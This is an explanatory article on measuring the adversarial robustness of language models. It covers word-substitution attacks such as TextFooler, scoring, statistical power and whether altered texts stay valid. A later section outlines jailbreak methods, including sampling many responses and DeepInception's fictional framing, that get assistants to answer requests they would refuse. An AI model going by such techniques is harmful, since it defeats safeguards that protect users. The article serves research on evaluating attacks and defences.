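# Task difficulty and realism in evaluating the adversarial robustness of language models

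## How is the adversarial robustness of a language model tested?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving right answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking a trained model. They take a set of texts whose correct answers they know, run a program that edits the texts one at a time, and count how often the model's answer goes from right to wrong. An edited text that causes such an error, even though its right answer has not changed, is an *adversarial example*. The model under attack is the *victim model*, and a *defence* is any method that makes it harder to attack.

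The idea of an adversarial attack came to text from image recognition. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an introductory page for the TextAttack software library, gives the standard example. A classifier recognises a photograph of a pig, but after someone adds faint computed noise, it labels the photograph an airliner with great confidence, while a person still sees the same pig. Text has no real equivalent of that noise, because readers can see nearly any change to a sentence (look-alike letters from another alphabet come closest to an exception). Attacks on text therefore make changes that keep the sentence similar to the original. Some introduce misspellings that a reader would correct without thinking. Others, called *word substitution attacks*, replace words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes.

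An attack result means little without a *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker may use. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives an early example. The attacker wanted to make a model classify positive film reviews as negative, and negative ones as positive. The attacker knew nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or training data, but could submit any text and see the predicted label and the model's confidence in it. The attacker could change at most 20% of a review's words, and had to find a successful set of changes within 20 rounds of 60 candidate texts each.

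Researchers call this kind of access black-box. A white-box attacker can also read the model's parameters and use them to calculate which words matter most. An attacker with *decision-only access* sees the final label but no confidence score, so it cannot tell whether an edit that didn't change the label brought the model closer to an error. The *query budget* is the number of times the attacker may query the victim model per text.

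### The two standard tasks

Most research on text attacks has used two tasks. One is *sentiment classification*, in which the model labels a passage, typically from a review, as positive or negative. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a negative review that begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Their program changed each "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" and made two more substitutions later in the review, and the model then labeled it positive.

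Robustness tests often use three sentiment datasets. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, known as IMDB, holds 25,000 strongly opinionated film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. The reviews are complete and average 215 words, according to *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the TextFooler attack. The Rotten Tomatoes set, or MR, consists of single sentences from reviews, about 20 words each. Attack papers credit it to Pang and Lee's *Seeing stars* (2005). SST-2 also consists of sentences from film reviews, with some 67,000 for training. It became common largely because *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included it in a benchmark of nine language tasks.

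The other task is *natural language inference* (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For example, if the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", the correct label is entailment.

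The pair comes from SNLI, a corpus of about 570,000 pairs described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Workers on the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk each saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Four other people then labelled each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the corpus. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%, so at least one person disagreed on roughly four in ten of the checked pairs even though no attacker had changed the text.

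By 2017 the best models were within a few percentage points of human accuracy on SNLI, whose sentences are short and literal because they are based on photo captions. To provide a harder test, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), a corpus of 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. In a typical item, the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" contradicts the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way". A leading model at the time scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.2% on MNLI. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so researchers can test models on kinds of writing they were not trained on.

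These datasets became the usual tests of adversarial robustness for practical reasons, although none was built with attackers in mind. Anyone can get the data. Stanford offers IMDB for download, SNLI has a Creative Commons licence, and most of MNLI is free to modify and redistribute. Labels are also easy to obtain. SNLI workers wrote each sentence to fit a given label, and customers' own star ratings provide the labels for Yelp's restaurant and business reviews. Each item has one right answer out of two or three, so a program can decide whether an attack has worked by comparing two labels.

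Short texts also take fewer queries to attack. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a pre-trained language model with 110 million parameters (far fewer than the assistants of 2026 have), they needed an average of 60 queries per SNLI pair, 166 per Rotten Tomatoes sentence and 4,403 per news article. The news articles averaged 885 words.

Precedent and software also helped make text classification and natural language inference the usual tests of adversarial robustness. Alzantot and colleagues tested on IMDB and SNLI. Jin and colleagues kept both, added five more datasets, and followed the earlier study in attacking 1,000 randomly chosen test items. The TextAttack library then offered 82 ready-trained victim models and 16 published attacks, each of which a user can run with a single command. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022)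 found that a large share of proposed defences had been tested only on some form of text classification. *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluated large language models on SNLI and MNLI, inference datasets that had earlier been used to test small classifiers.

### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) treats every attack on text as a search problem with four components. The *goal function* decides whether the attack has succeeded, for instance whether the model now gives any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. The *constraints* are rules the altered text must satisfy, such as a minimum similarity to the original or a clean result from a grammar checker. The *transformation* generates candidate edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym from a thesaurus or replacing a letter. The *search method* chooses which edits to try, and in what order.

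In symbols, let $F$ be the victim model and $x$ a text that it classifies correctly. The attack looks for an altered text $x_{adv}$ such that

$$G(F, x_{adv}) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x_{adv}) = 1 \ \text{for every constraint } i,$$

where $G$ is the goal function and each $C_i$ returns 1 if the text obeys that rule. The condition in the definition of an adversarial example, that the right answer has not changed, appears nowhere in this formula. A program cannot check it directly. The constraints stand in for it, and many texts that satisfy them turn out to be invalid when people read them.

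Three attacks from the library show how the parts combine. DeepWordBug works by misspelling; the other two substitute words.

| Attack | Goal | Constraints | Transformation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | Limit on character edits | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Greedy, most important words first |
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues | Any wrong label | Share of words changed; fluency; closeness of old and new word | Near-synonyms | Genetic algorithm, which recombines the most promising candidates |
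| TextFooler | Any wrong label | Closeness of old and new word; same part of speech; sentence similarity | Near-synonyms | Greedy, most important words first |

Since the parts are interchangeable, a researcher can replace one and keep the rest. For example, changing TextFooler's goal function can turn it into an attack on a translation system.

### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is a black-box attack that needs the model's confidence scores. It starts from a text $X$ with correct label $Y$ and proceeds as follows.

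1. **Rank the words.** The program deletes each word $w_i$ in turn, submits the shortened text, and records how far the model's score for the correct label falls: $I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$. If the deletion alone flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's score. It sorts the words by this number and drops function words such as "the" and "when".
2. **Propose near-synonyms.** For the top-ranked word it looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, lists of numbers that place each word in a space. Earlier researchers had adjusted these vectors to put synonyms close together. A neighbour must have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word.
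3. **Filter them.** Candidates with a different part of speech go. The program puts each survivor into the sentence, converts the old and new sentences into vectors with a model called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and throws out any candidate whose sentence falls below a similarity threshold.
4. **Test, then stop or continue.** The program submits the remaining versions to the victim. If any of them flips the label, it keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitution that lowers the correct label's score the most, and returns to step 2 with the next word on the list. If the list runs out, the attack has failed on that text.

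Jin and colleagues describe step 3 in two different ways. In their prose, they compare each new sentence with the original, but in their pseudocode they compare it with the current version, which may already contain several substitutions. If the comparison is with the current version, a series of small changes could each pass the filter while the text drifts far from the original.

An attack on a short review can succeed after one word substitution. A BERT-based classifier labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler changes "perfect" to "spotless", the classifier labels it negative with 100% confidence.

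*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020), a companion paper from the University of Virginia group that wrote TextAttack, gives an example with an even smaller edit. A BERT model trained on Rotten Tomatoes reviews correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but predicts positive when "film" is changed to "films". A modified version of TextFooler with stricter constraints produced this edit. The example is unusually clear because, although the plural is a little odd, no reader would take the sentence for a recommendation.

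The ranking in step 1 makes the attack much stronger. BERT got 11.5% of the Rotten Tomatoes items right under the full attack, but 68.3% when Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead and altered the same share of words. The sentence-similarity filter weakens the attack but keeps the altered texts closer to the originals. Without the filter, BERT's score fell to 6.2%.

### How researchers score an attack

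Suppose a test uses $N$ inputs. The model classifies $C$ of them correctly before the attack, and the attack flips $S$ of those $C$ to a wrong label. Three figures follow:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{C}{N}, \qquad \text{ASR} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{after-attack accuracy} = \frac{C - S}{N}.$$

The attack changes only inputs that the model first got right. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of these inputs that the attack turns into errors. After-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model gets right both before and after the attack.

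Take an invented case with 1,000 inputs. The model gets 900 right, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The attack flips 810 of the 900. The ASR is 810/900, or 90%, and the after-attack accuracy is 90/1,000, or 9%. Now take a weaker model that gets 700 right and loses 630 of them. Its ASR is also 90%, but its after-attack accuracy is 7%. The two measures can therefore disagree about whether one model is more robust than another, and the reason is simply that after-attack accuracy also depends on how good the model was to begin with:

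$$\text{after-attack accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

The relation is useful for comparing papers that report only one of the two. Jin and colleagues give BERT's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes as 86.0% before TextFooler and 11.5% after it, which implies an ASR of 86.6%, the same figure as in Morris and colleagues' reassessment of the attack.

Goyal and colleagues use a different denominator, the number of adversarial samples generated. This matches the formula above only if the program produces one sample for every input it attacks, including those on which it fails. Along with the success rate, papers usually report the share of words changed, the similarity of the new text to the old, or the number of queries.

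### Three kinds of defence

*Adversarial training* adds attacked examples, with their original correct labels, to a model's training data. Jin and colleagues generated such examples once and retrained BERT on the enlarged set. Morris and colleagues' library first trains the model on clean text, then switches to an attacked copy of the training data, which it regenerates periodically to target the model's current weaknesses. Researchers disagree about how much adversarial training helps.

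*Detection* checks text for signs of tampering before it reaches the model, then rejects the text or tries to repair it. The simplest case is a spell-checker, which works only against misspellings.

*Certified defences* aim to prove that no edit from a stated set, such as any combination of listed synonyms, can change the model's prediction for a given input. Some compute limits on the model's scores across the whole set of edits at once. Others classify many copies of the text, each with random words masked out, and take a majority vote.

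Certified defences are evaluated by *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. This is a lower bound on the model's accuracy against any attack limited to the stated edits, but it does not cover other edits. After-attack accuracy, by contrast, can overestimate robustness, since a better search might succeed on texts where the original attack failed.

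## When does a benchmark show that one attack is better than another?

A benchmark has *separation* if it can show a reliable difference between two attacks or two defences. A difference is reliable if it would probably appear again on a fresh sample of the same kind of inputs. That depends on how far apart the two scores are and how much each score varies by chance from sample to sample.

### Ceiling and floor effects

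When nearly every attack succeeds, strong and weak attacks all score close to 100%, so the scores no longer distinguish them. This is a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* is the same problem when nearly every attack fails and all the scores are close to 0%.

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) adapted to text a search method that works well against image classifiers, and tested whether it beat the methods in the TextAttack library. They attacked BERT on Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI with ten search methods, first under strict constraints and then under none. The strict constraints required the old and new words to have the same part of speech and a similarity of at least 0.9, and the old and new sentences to score at least 0.9 on BERTScore, a measure of how alike two sentences are. In an appendix, they lowered both thresholds to 0.7 and reran eight of the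 methods. They also ran a crude baseline that swaps in randomly chosen neighbours of a word, keeps the swaps that help, and continues until the label flips or it reaches a limit.

| Constraints | Rotten Tomatoes: search methods | Rotten Tomatoes: random sampling | SNLI: search methods | SNLI: random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.9) | 16.8–22.0% | 17.3% | 18.3–21.2% | 18.7% |
| Intermediate (0.7) | 60.5–90.2% | 63.9% | 81.7–90.1% | 84.5% |
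| None | 97.9–100% | 98.7% | 98.1–100% | 99.9% |

Under the strict constraints, random sampling did as well on Rotten Tomatoes as greedy search with TextFooler's deletion ranking, which broke 17.0% of the sentences. (Random sampling had one advantage, since it could change the same word repeatedly.)

This is because the strict thresholds leave very little to search. Among the 65,713 words with vectors, the average word has only 0.72 neighbours with a similarity of 0.9 or more. Words with at least one such neighbour have 2.63 on average, and the other two constraints remove some of those. A program can try nearly everything the constraints permit, so good and poor search methods break much the same sentences. With no constraints, each word has 50 possible replacements, and so many of them flip the label that even a poor search method soon finds one.

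Berger and colleagues concluded that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on black-box attacks. Their intermediate results support the claim about constraints more directly than the claim about tasks. On Rotten Tomatoes, lowering the thresholds to 0.7 spread the methods over 30 percentage points, with the same sentences and the same model. On SNLI, however, excluding Berger and colleagues' own attack, the other seven methods still fell within about three points of each other. Looser thresholds also let through more texts whose meaning has changed, so a wider spread doesn't necessarily make the comparison better.

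A year earlier, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) found similar bunching in *Searching for a Search Method*, along with another way to widen the spread. On 500 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, their ten search methods scored between 17.0% and 21.8% against BERT when replacements came from word vectors under strict thresholds. The same methods scored between 48.8% and 82.4% when replacements came from HowNet, a knowledge base of word meanings, without the word-similarity threshold.

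### Better search or looser constraints?

If constraints affect the scores this much, an attack can achieve a higher success rate without using a better search method. Suppose a text has $W$ words, each with $T$ permitted replacements. The text has $(T+1)^W - 1$ altered versions. For a 20-word review with three replacements per word, that is about a trillion. Looser constraints increase $T$, which makes it more likely that some version fools the model.

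Yoo and colleagues complained that researchers who proposed a new search method often changed the constraints at the same time. One of their examples was TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues compared with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack even though the two had different constraints. Yoo and colleagues considered a 2019 comparison by Zhang and colleagues worse, because Zhang's team claimed to beat the genetic attack after dropping the constraints meant to preserve the text's meaning.

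Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing the searches under the same constraints. They ran TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic search against BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes samples, once with TextFooler's own constraints and once with stricter ones, whose thresholds they had set from human ratings.

| Constraints | Greedy: ASR | Genetic: ASR | Greedy: average queries | Genetic: average queries |
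|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (TextFooler's own) | 91.1% | 95.0% | 77 | 3,226 |
| Strict | 10.6% | 12.0% | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search scored higher both times. Morris and colleagues therefore attributed TextFooler's higher reported success to its looser constraints rather than to a better search. They tested only one dataset and one victim model, but in a benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, the genetic search also beat greedy search with TextFooler's ranking in 14 of 15 combinations of model, dataset and source of replacements.

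To get this advantage, the genetic search needed about 42 times as many queries under the loose constraints and about 164 times as many under the strict ones.

The 3.9-point difference between the two searches is also smaller than the 4.5-point difference between two runs of nominally the same attack in the same paper. One of those runs, from a separate experiment on the same dataset and model, produced the earlier figure of 86.6% for TextFooler.

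### How many inputs does a comparison need?

Whether 3.9 points or 1.4 points means anything depends on the number of inputs. A rough calculation treats the two attacks as if they had run on separate random samples of $n$ inputs each. If their success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

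With $n = 1{,}000$, the standard error under the loose constraints is 1.13 percentage points, so the gap of 3.9 points is about 3.4 standard errors. Under the strict constraints the standard error is 1.42 points and the gap is about 1.0 standard error. By convention a gap counts as statistically significant above 1.96 standard errors, which two equally good attacks would exceed by chance about one time in twenty. So the loose comparison favours the genetic search clearly, and the strict one is compatible with no difference at all. (If the 1,000 samples include some that BERT got wrong before any attack, the true denominators are smaller and both results slightly weaker.)

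The chance that an experiment will detect a real difference is its *statistical power*. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, surveyed power in language-processing research, where few authors had considered it. Researchers usually want at least 80%. For that, at the usual significance level, each attack needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

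inputs. If the true success rates were the ones Morris and colleagues observed, this comes to roughly 660 inputs per method under the loose constraints and 8,000 under the strict ones. Rotten Tomatoes cannot supply 8,000 test sentences. Morris and colleagues trained on 90% of it, which was 9,595 sentences, and that leaves about 1,070.

These figures are for planning a new experiment. Card and colleagues warn against using an observed result to calculate the power of the experiment that produced it. They also point out that when samples are small, only a large observed gap can reach significance, so significant gaps tend to be larger than the real ones, and some have the wrong sign.

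Ceiling and floor effects make attacks harder to compare because they shrink the gap between success rates. A success rate varies less from sample to sample near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so a gap of a given size takes fewer inputs to detect there. Detecting a gap of 3.9 points centred on 50% would take about 2,600 inputs per method, four times as many as the same gap between 91.1% and 95.0%. But attacks that differ by 20 or 30 points in the middle of the scale may differ by only two near either end, and the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap.

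Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement in clean accuracy that would be detectable with 80% power on several standard test sets. For SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences, it was about 1.0 percentage point, while the improvements that researchers had claimed averaged 0.57. For MNLI, which has two test sets of about 9,800 pairs each, it was about 0.7 points, while claimed improvements averaged 0.97 and 1.29. These estimates assume two accurate models that agree on most inputs. When attacks are compared on 500 or 1,000 inputs, the gap between them will often need to be much larger to be detectable.

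Agreement matters because Morris and colleagues ran both searches on the same samples, and the rough calculation ignores this. The standard remedy is *McNemar's test*, which looks only at inputs where the two methods had different outcomes. Let $b$ be the number that only the greedy search broke and $c$ the number that only the genetic search broke. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(c-b)^2}{b+c},$$

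and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual level.

The published totals give $c - b$, which is 39 under the loose constraints and 14 under the strict ones, but not $b + c$, the number of inputs on which the two searches disagree. Under the loose constraints, this hardly matters. The greedy search failed on 89 inputs and the genetic search on 50, so they can disagree on at most 139, and the statistic is at least 10.9. Under the strict constraints, the conclusion depends on $b + c$. If the genetic search broke every sentence that the greedy search broke and 14 more, the statistic is 14, which is strong evidence. If the two searches' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 200 sentences, and the statistic would be about 1. The difference is statistically significant only if they disagree on fewer than about 50 sentences. Per-input results would settle the question without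 any new queries.

### Success against query budget

An attack's success rate is the share of inputs it has broken by the time it stops, but some attacks make far more queries than others before stopping. On SNLI with strict word-vector constraints, Yoo and colleagues found that greedy search broke 19.8% of sentence pairs with an average of 7 queries. Particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of 60 altered texts over up to 20 rounds, broke 20.1% with an average of 1,248. The success rates are nearly the same, but an attacker who pays for each query would prefer greedy search.

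A curve shows what the single figure leaves out. Let $T_i$ be the number of queries an attack has used when it first breaks input $i$, or infinity if it never does. For a query budget of $q$ per input, the success rate among the $C$ inputs that the model first got right is

$$S(q) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } T_i \le q}{C}.$$

The usual ASR is the right-hand end of this curve, and average query counts are a poor substitute for the rest. Yoo and colleagues, for instance, average only over inputs where the attack succeeded, which leaves out the queries it used in failed attempts.

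Yoo and colleagues plotted such curves, with budgets of up to 3,000 queries for Rotten Tomatoes and SNLI and 20,000 for the longer Yelp reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, greedy search with a word ranking did best at small budgets, but plain greedy search and beam search (which keeps several of the best candidates at each round) overtook it at larger ones. Plain greedy search reconsiders every position before each change, so the number of queries it needs grows with the square of the text's length, whereas ranked search takes each word once. But deletion ranking uses one query per word before the first substitution, so at the very smallest budgets a search that took the words in random order did better than ranked search. On SNLI, the benefit of ranking did not make up for the queries it used.

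The curves cross, so which search is best depends on the budget. An author who reports only one point on each curve can determine which search looks best by choosing that point.

Curves can also separate methods whose success rates are all near 100%, but the share of words altered matters as well as the number of queries. On SNLI with no constraints, Berger and colleagues' greedy search succeeded on every pair with an average of 422 queries, and random sampling succeeded on 99.9% with about 7. However, random sampling altered 16.3% of the words in each text, compared with 5.9% for the greedy search.

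The same problem affects current work on *jailbreaks*, attacks that get an AI assistant to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison on the model Llama 2 13B, in which a method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% and an older one, GCG, scored 31%. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 responses to each request, and only the most promising was judged. GCG got one response per request. It ran 500 optimisation steps, each producing a candidate text to append to the request, but only the last candidate was tried. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

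Chouldechova and colleagues then varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time, except at the highest settings, while the chance that at least one of 49 responses succeeded rose with the randomness. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. One always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while the other complies with each request one time in five. Both score 20% on a single try, but with 49 tries per request, the first still scores 20% and the second scores nearly 100%.

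Changing the budget can even reverse a ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that rewrites the request with DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story. On the model Vicuna-7B, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception could use one. When each could use five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal. The experiment covered only 50 requests, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about an attack's other settings, arguing that a single success rate is incomplete without the spread across the variants tested.

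### Inputs that are easy or hard for every attack

Whether a benchmark can separate two attacks also depends on its inputs. An input that every attack or no attack breaks adds nothing to $b$ or $c$ in McNemar's test.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, measured how easy an input is to attack by the smallest change that flips the model's answer:

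$$\hat\delta = \min_{\tilde{x} \in A,\; F(\tilde{x}) \neq F(x)} G(x, \tilde{x}).$$

Here $A$ is the set of altered texts the attack's rules allow, and $G$ is a distance between the original and the altered text, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors. For TextFooler, they called an input attackable if this distance was below 0.15 and robust if it was above 0.35.

Raina and Gales ranked the same inputs by $\hat\delta$ under TextFooler and under BAE, an attack that takes its replacement words from a language model. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.03 to 0.17 across three models and two datasets (film reviews and tweets). Raina and Gales also ran four attacks on film-review sentences against four models. Each attack alone broke 61% to 85% of the sentences that a model had first got right, but 96% to 98% were broken by at least one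 of the four.

They found the second result surprising and took it as evidence that different attacks break different inputs. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the attacks failed together more often than they would by chance. Against BERT, the four attacks failed on 19%, 36%, 22% and 19% of the sentences. If those failures were unrelated, all four would fail together on only 0.3% of sentences, but they did so on 3.9%. A few sentences therefore seem to be hard for every attack. Still, the weakest attack failed on 36% of sentences and only 3.9% resisted all four, so at least 32% fell to some attacks and not to others. Those are the sentences that can distinguish one attack from another.

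Deleting the easy inputs from a benchmark can widen the gap between two attacks' scores without adding evidence that one attack is better. Suppose that in the loose comparison of Morris and colleagues, both searches broke the same 880 inputs, the greedy search alone broke 31 more, the genetic search alone broke 70, and neither broke the last 19. Deleting the 880 changes the scores from 91.1% and 95.0% to 26% and 58%, but the evidence depends on $b$ and $c$, which are still 31 and 70. To gain power, the benchmark's makers would have to replace the deleted inputs with new ones on which the searches disagree.

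Such inputs are hard to find in advance, because an input's difficulty for one attack is a poor guide to its difficulty for another. Raina and Gales trained a small network to recognise inputs that were easy or hard for TextFooler, then tested it on BAE. The network was no better than a simple rule based on the models' average confidence at recognising inputs that were easy for BAE. It was somewhat better at recognising hard inputs among film reviews, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.25 against 0.13, but on tweets both scores were close to zero.

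Raina and Gales blame the attacks' differing rules, since TextFooler may be allowed to use a text that BAE is not. Two searches under the same constraints can use the same texts, so both must fail on any input where no permitted edit flips the label. Under strict constraints, that is probably most inputs. The greedy and genetic searches may therefore have had different results on far fewer than 200 sentences. If so, a paired test could give evidence that the 1.4-point difference is real, even though the rough calculation did not.

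## Do the altered texts keep their correct answer?

If an attack changes both a text's correct label and the model's prediction, the model may have been right both times. An altered text is *valid* if people would still give it the original's correct label. Judging how fragile BERT is therefore requires knowing how many of TextFooler's successes under its loose constraints are valid.

### One word can change everything or nothing

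The sentiment of a one-sentence review often depends on a couple of adjectives. In one Rotten Tomatoes sentence, three film-makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed the description to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative. Most readers would probably also judge the altered sentence negative.

Full-length reviews are more likely to keep their correct answer when a word is changed, because they usually express their verdict more than once. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, give the example of a review that calls a film one of the dullest its writer has ever seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which reverses the meaning of the sentence. People who read the altered review still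 rated its sentiment 1.0 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), presumably because the rest of the review was clearly negative.

Inference items have no such redundancy. In one SNLI pair, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". An attack that changes "men" to "boys" makes the correct answer neutral, since the males might be adults, and one that changes "some" to "no" makes it contradiction. Both new sentences are short, grammatical and very similar to the original, so a similarity score gives little indication that the answer has changed.

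A change to a text can also preserve its meaning or its correct label without preserving both. Changing "film" to "comedy" in a hostile review changes the meaning, but the review is still hostile. Morris and colleagues give the opposite example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Most attacks on text try to preserve the label by preserving the meaning, and a study's conclusions depend a good deal on which of the two it measures.

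### Four constraints

Morris and colleagues sorted the rules that attacks claim to follow into four kinds and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | An alteration that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "a summer's day" becomes "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compare" becomes "Shall I compares" |
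| Overlap | Few characters or words differ | Stray characters throughout, with "5umm3r" for "summer" |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | "Shall I" becomes "Am I gonna" |

Only the semantics constraint directly concerns whether an altered text keeps its correct answer. A clumsy or misspelt review can still be clearly negative. Whether an attacker needs it to look unaltered depends on their situation.

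Morris and colleagues then checked whether two attacks, TextFooler and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, met their intended rules. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered reviews that had fooled the model. Ten crowd workers compared each one with the original and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that an altered text should average at least 4, the value for "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

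The wording of the question matters. Earlier studies often asked people how *similar* the two texts were, and people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when a differing word reverses the meaning. The newer question is better, but its results are still uncertain, since on average only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer for a given pair.

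The two attacks also preserved grammar less well than their designers intended. LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 examples, the checker flagged "to" followed by the wrong verb form (as in "want to knew") 2 times in the originals and 123 times in the altered texts.

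In the test of non-suspicion, workers saw original and altered Rotten Tomatoes texts in shuffled order and tried to identify which ones a computer had changed. They made 1,000 judgements on each kind of text and were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But 43% of the altered texts still passed as real.

### TFAdjusted

Morris and colleagues built TFAdjusted to test whether an attack could satisfy the constraints and still work. It combines TextFooler's search with the strict constraints from their comparison of search methods. They first had workers judge whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used these judgments to set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new word. They then generated examples at sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had workers rate 100 from each. At 0.98, the workers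 on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. TFAdjusted also rejects any edit in which LanguageTool detects a new error.

The table gives the ASR against BERT, along with what happened when Morris and colleagues removed one similarity threshold and kept everything else.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | ASR, TextFooler | ASR, TFAdjusted | ASR without word threshold | ASR without sentence threshold |
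|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

The success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points. The word threshold caused most of the drop, which fits Berger and colleagues' count of fewer than one neighbour per word at a similarity of 0.9. Without the threshold, the attack again broke more than half of the inputs on every dataset, and on IMDB it did slightly better than TextFooler. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset.

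The altered texts also became harder to spot. Workers picked them out with 58.8% accuracy, down from 69.2%.

Morris and colleagues concluded that BERT-style models are fairly robust to synonym substitution when the substitutions preserve meaning and grammar. For the reviews, the ratings support at least the premise that TFAdjusted's texts are better. Nobody rated the altered SNLI and MNLI pairs. The study reused thresholds chosen from people's reactions to reviews, and these may be wrong for inference, as a word pair like "men" and "boys" shows.

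### Labels survive more often than meanings

The simplest way to test whether an altered text keeps its label is to show people that text alone and ask them to label it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 participants and nine word-substitution attacks on models trained on IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. No text was longer than 50 words. Each participant labelled five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, so nobody labelled two versions of the same review, and said whether each looked like the work of a person or a computer. Later in the questionnaire, participants saw originals beside their altered versions and rated how well the meaning had survived, from 1 to 4.

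Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The second figure matters, since people who mislabel 11% of untouched reviews will mislabel some altered ones for reasons that have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose a share $f$ of the altered texts really did switch sentiment, and participants erred at the same rate on all texts. Then

$$0.7186 = 0.8878\,(1-f) + 0.1122\,f,$$

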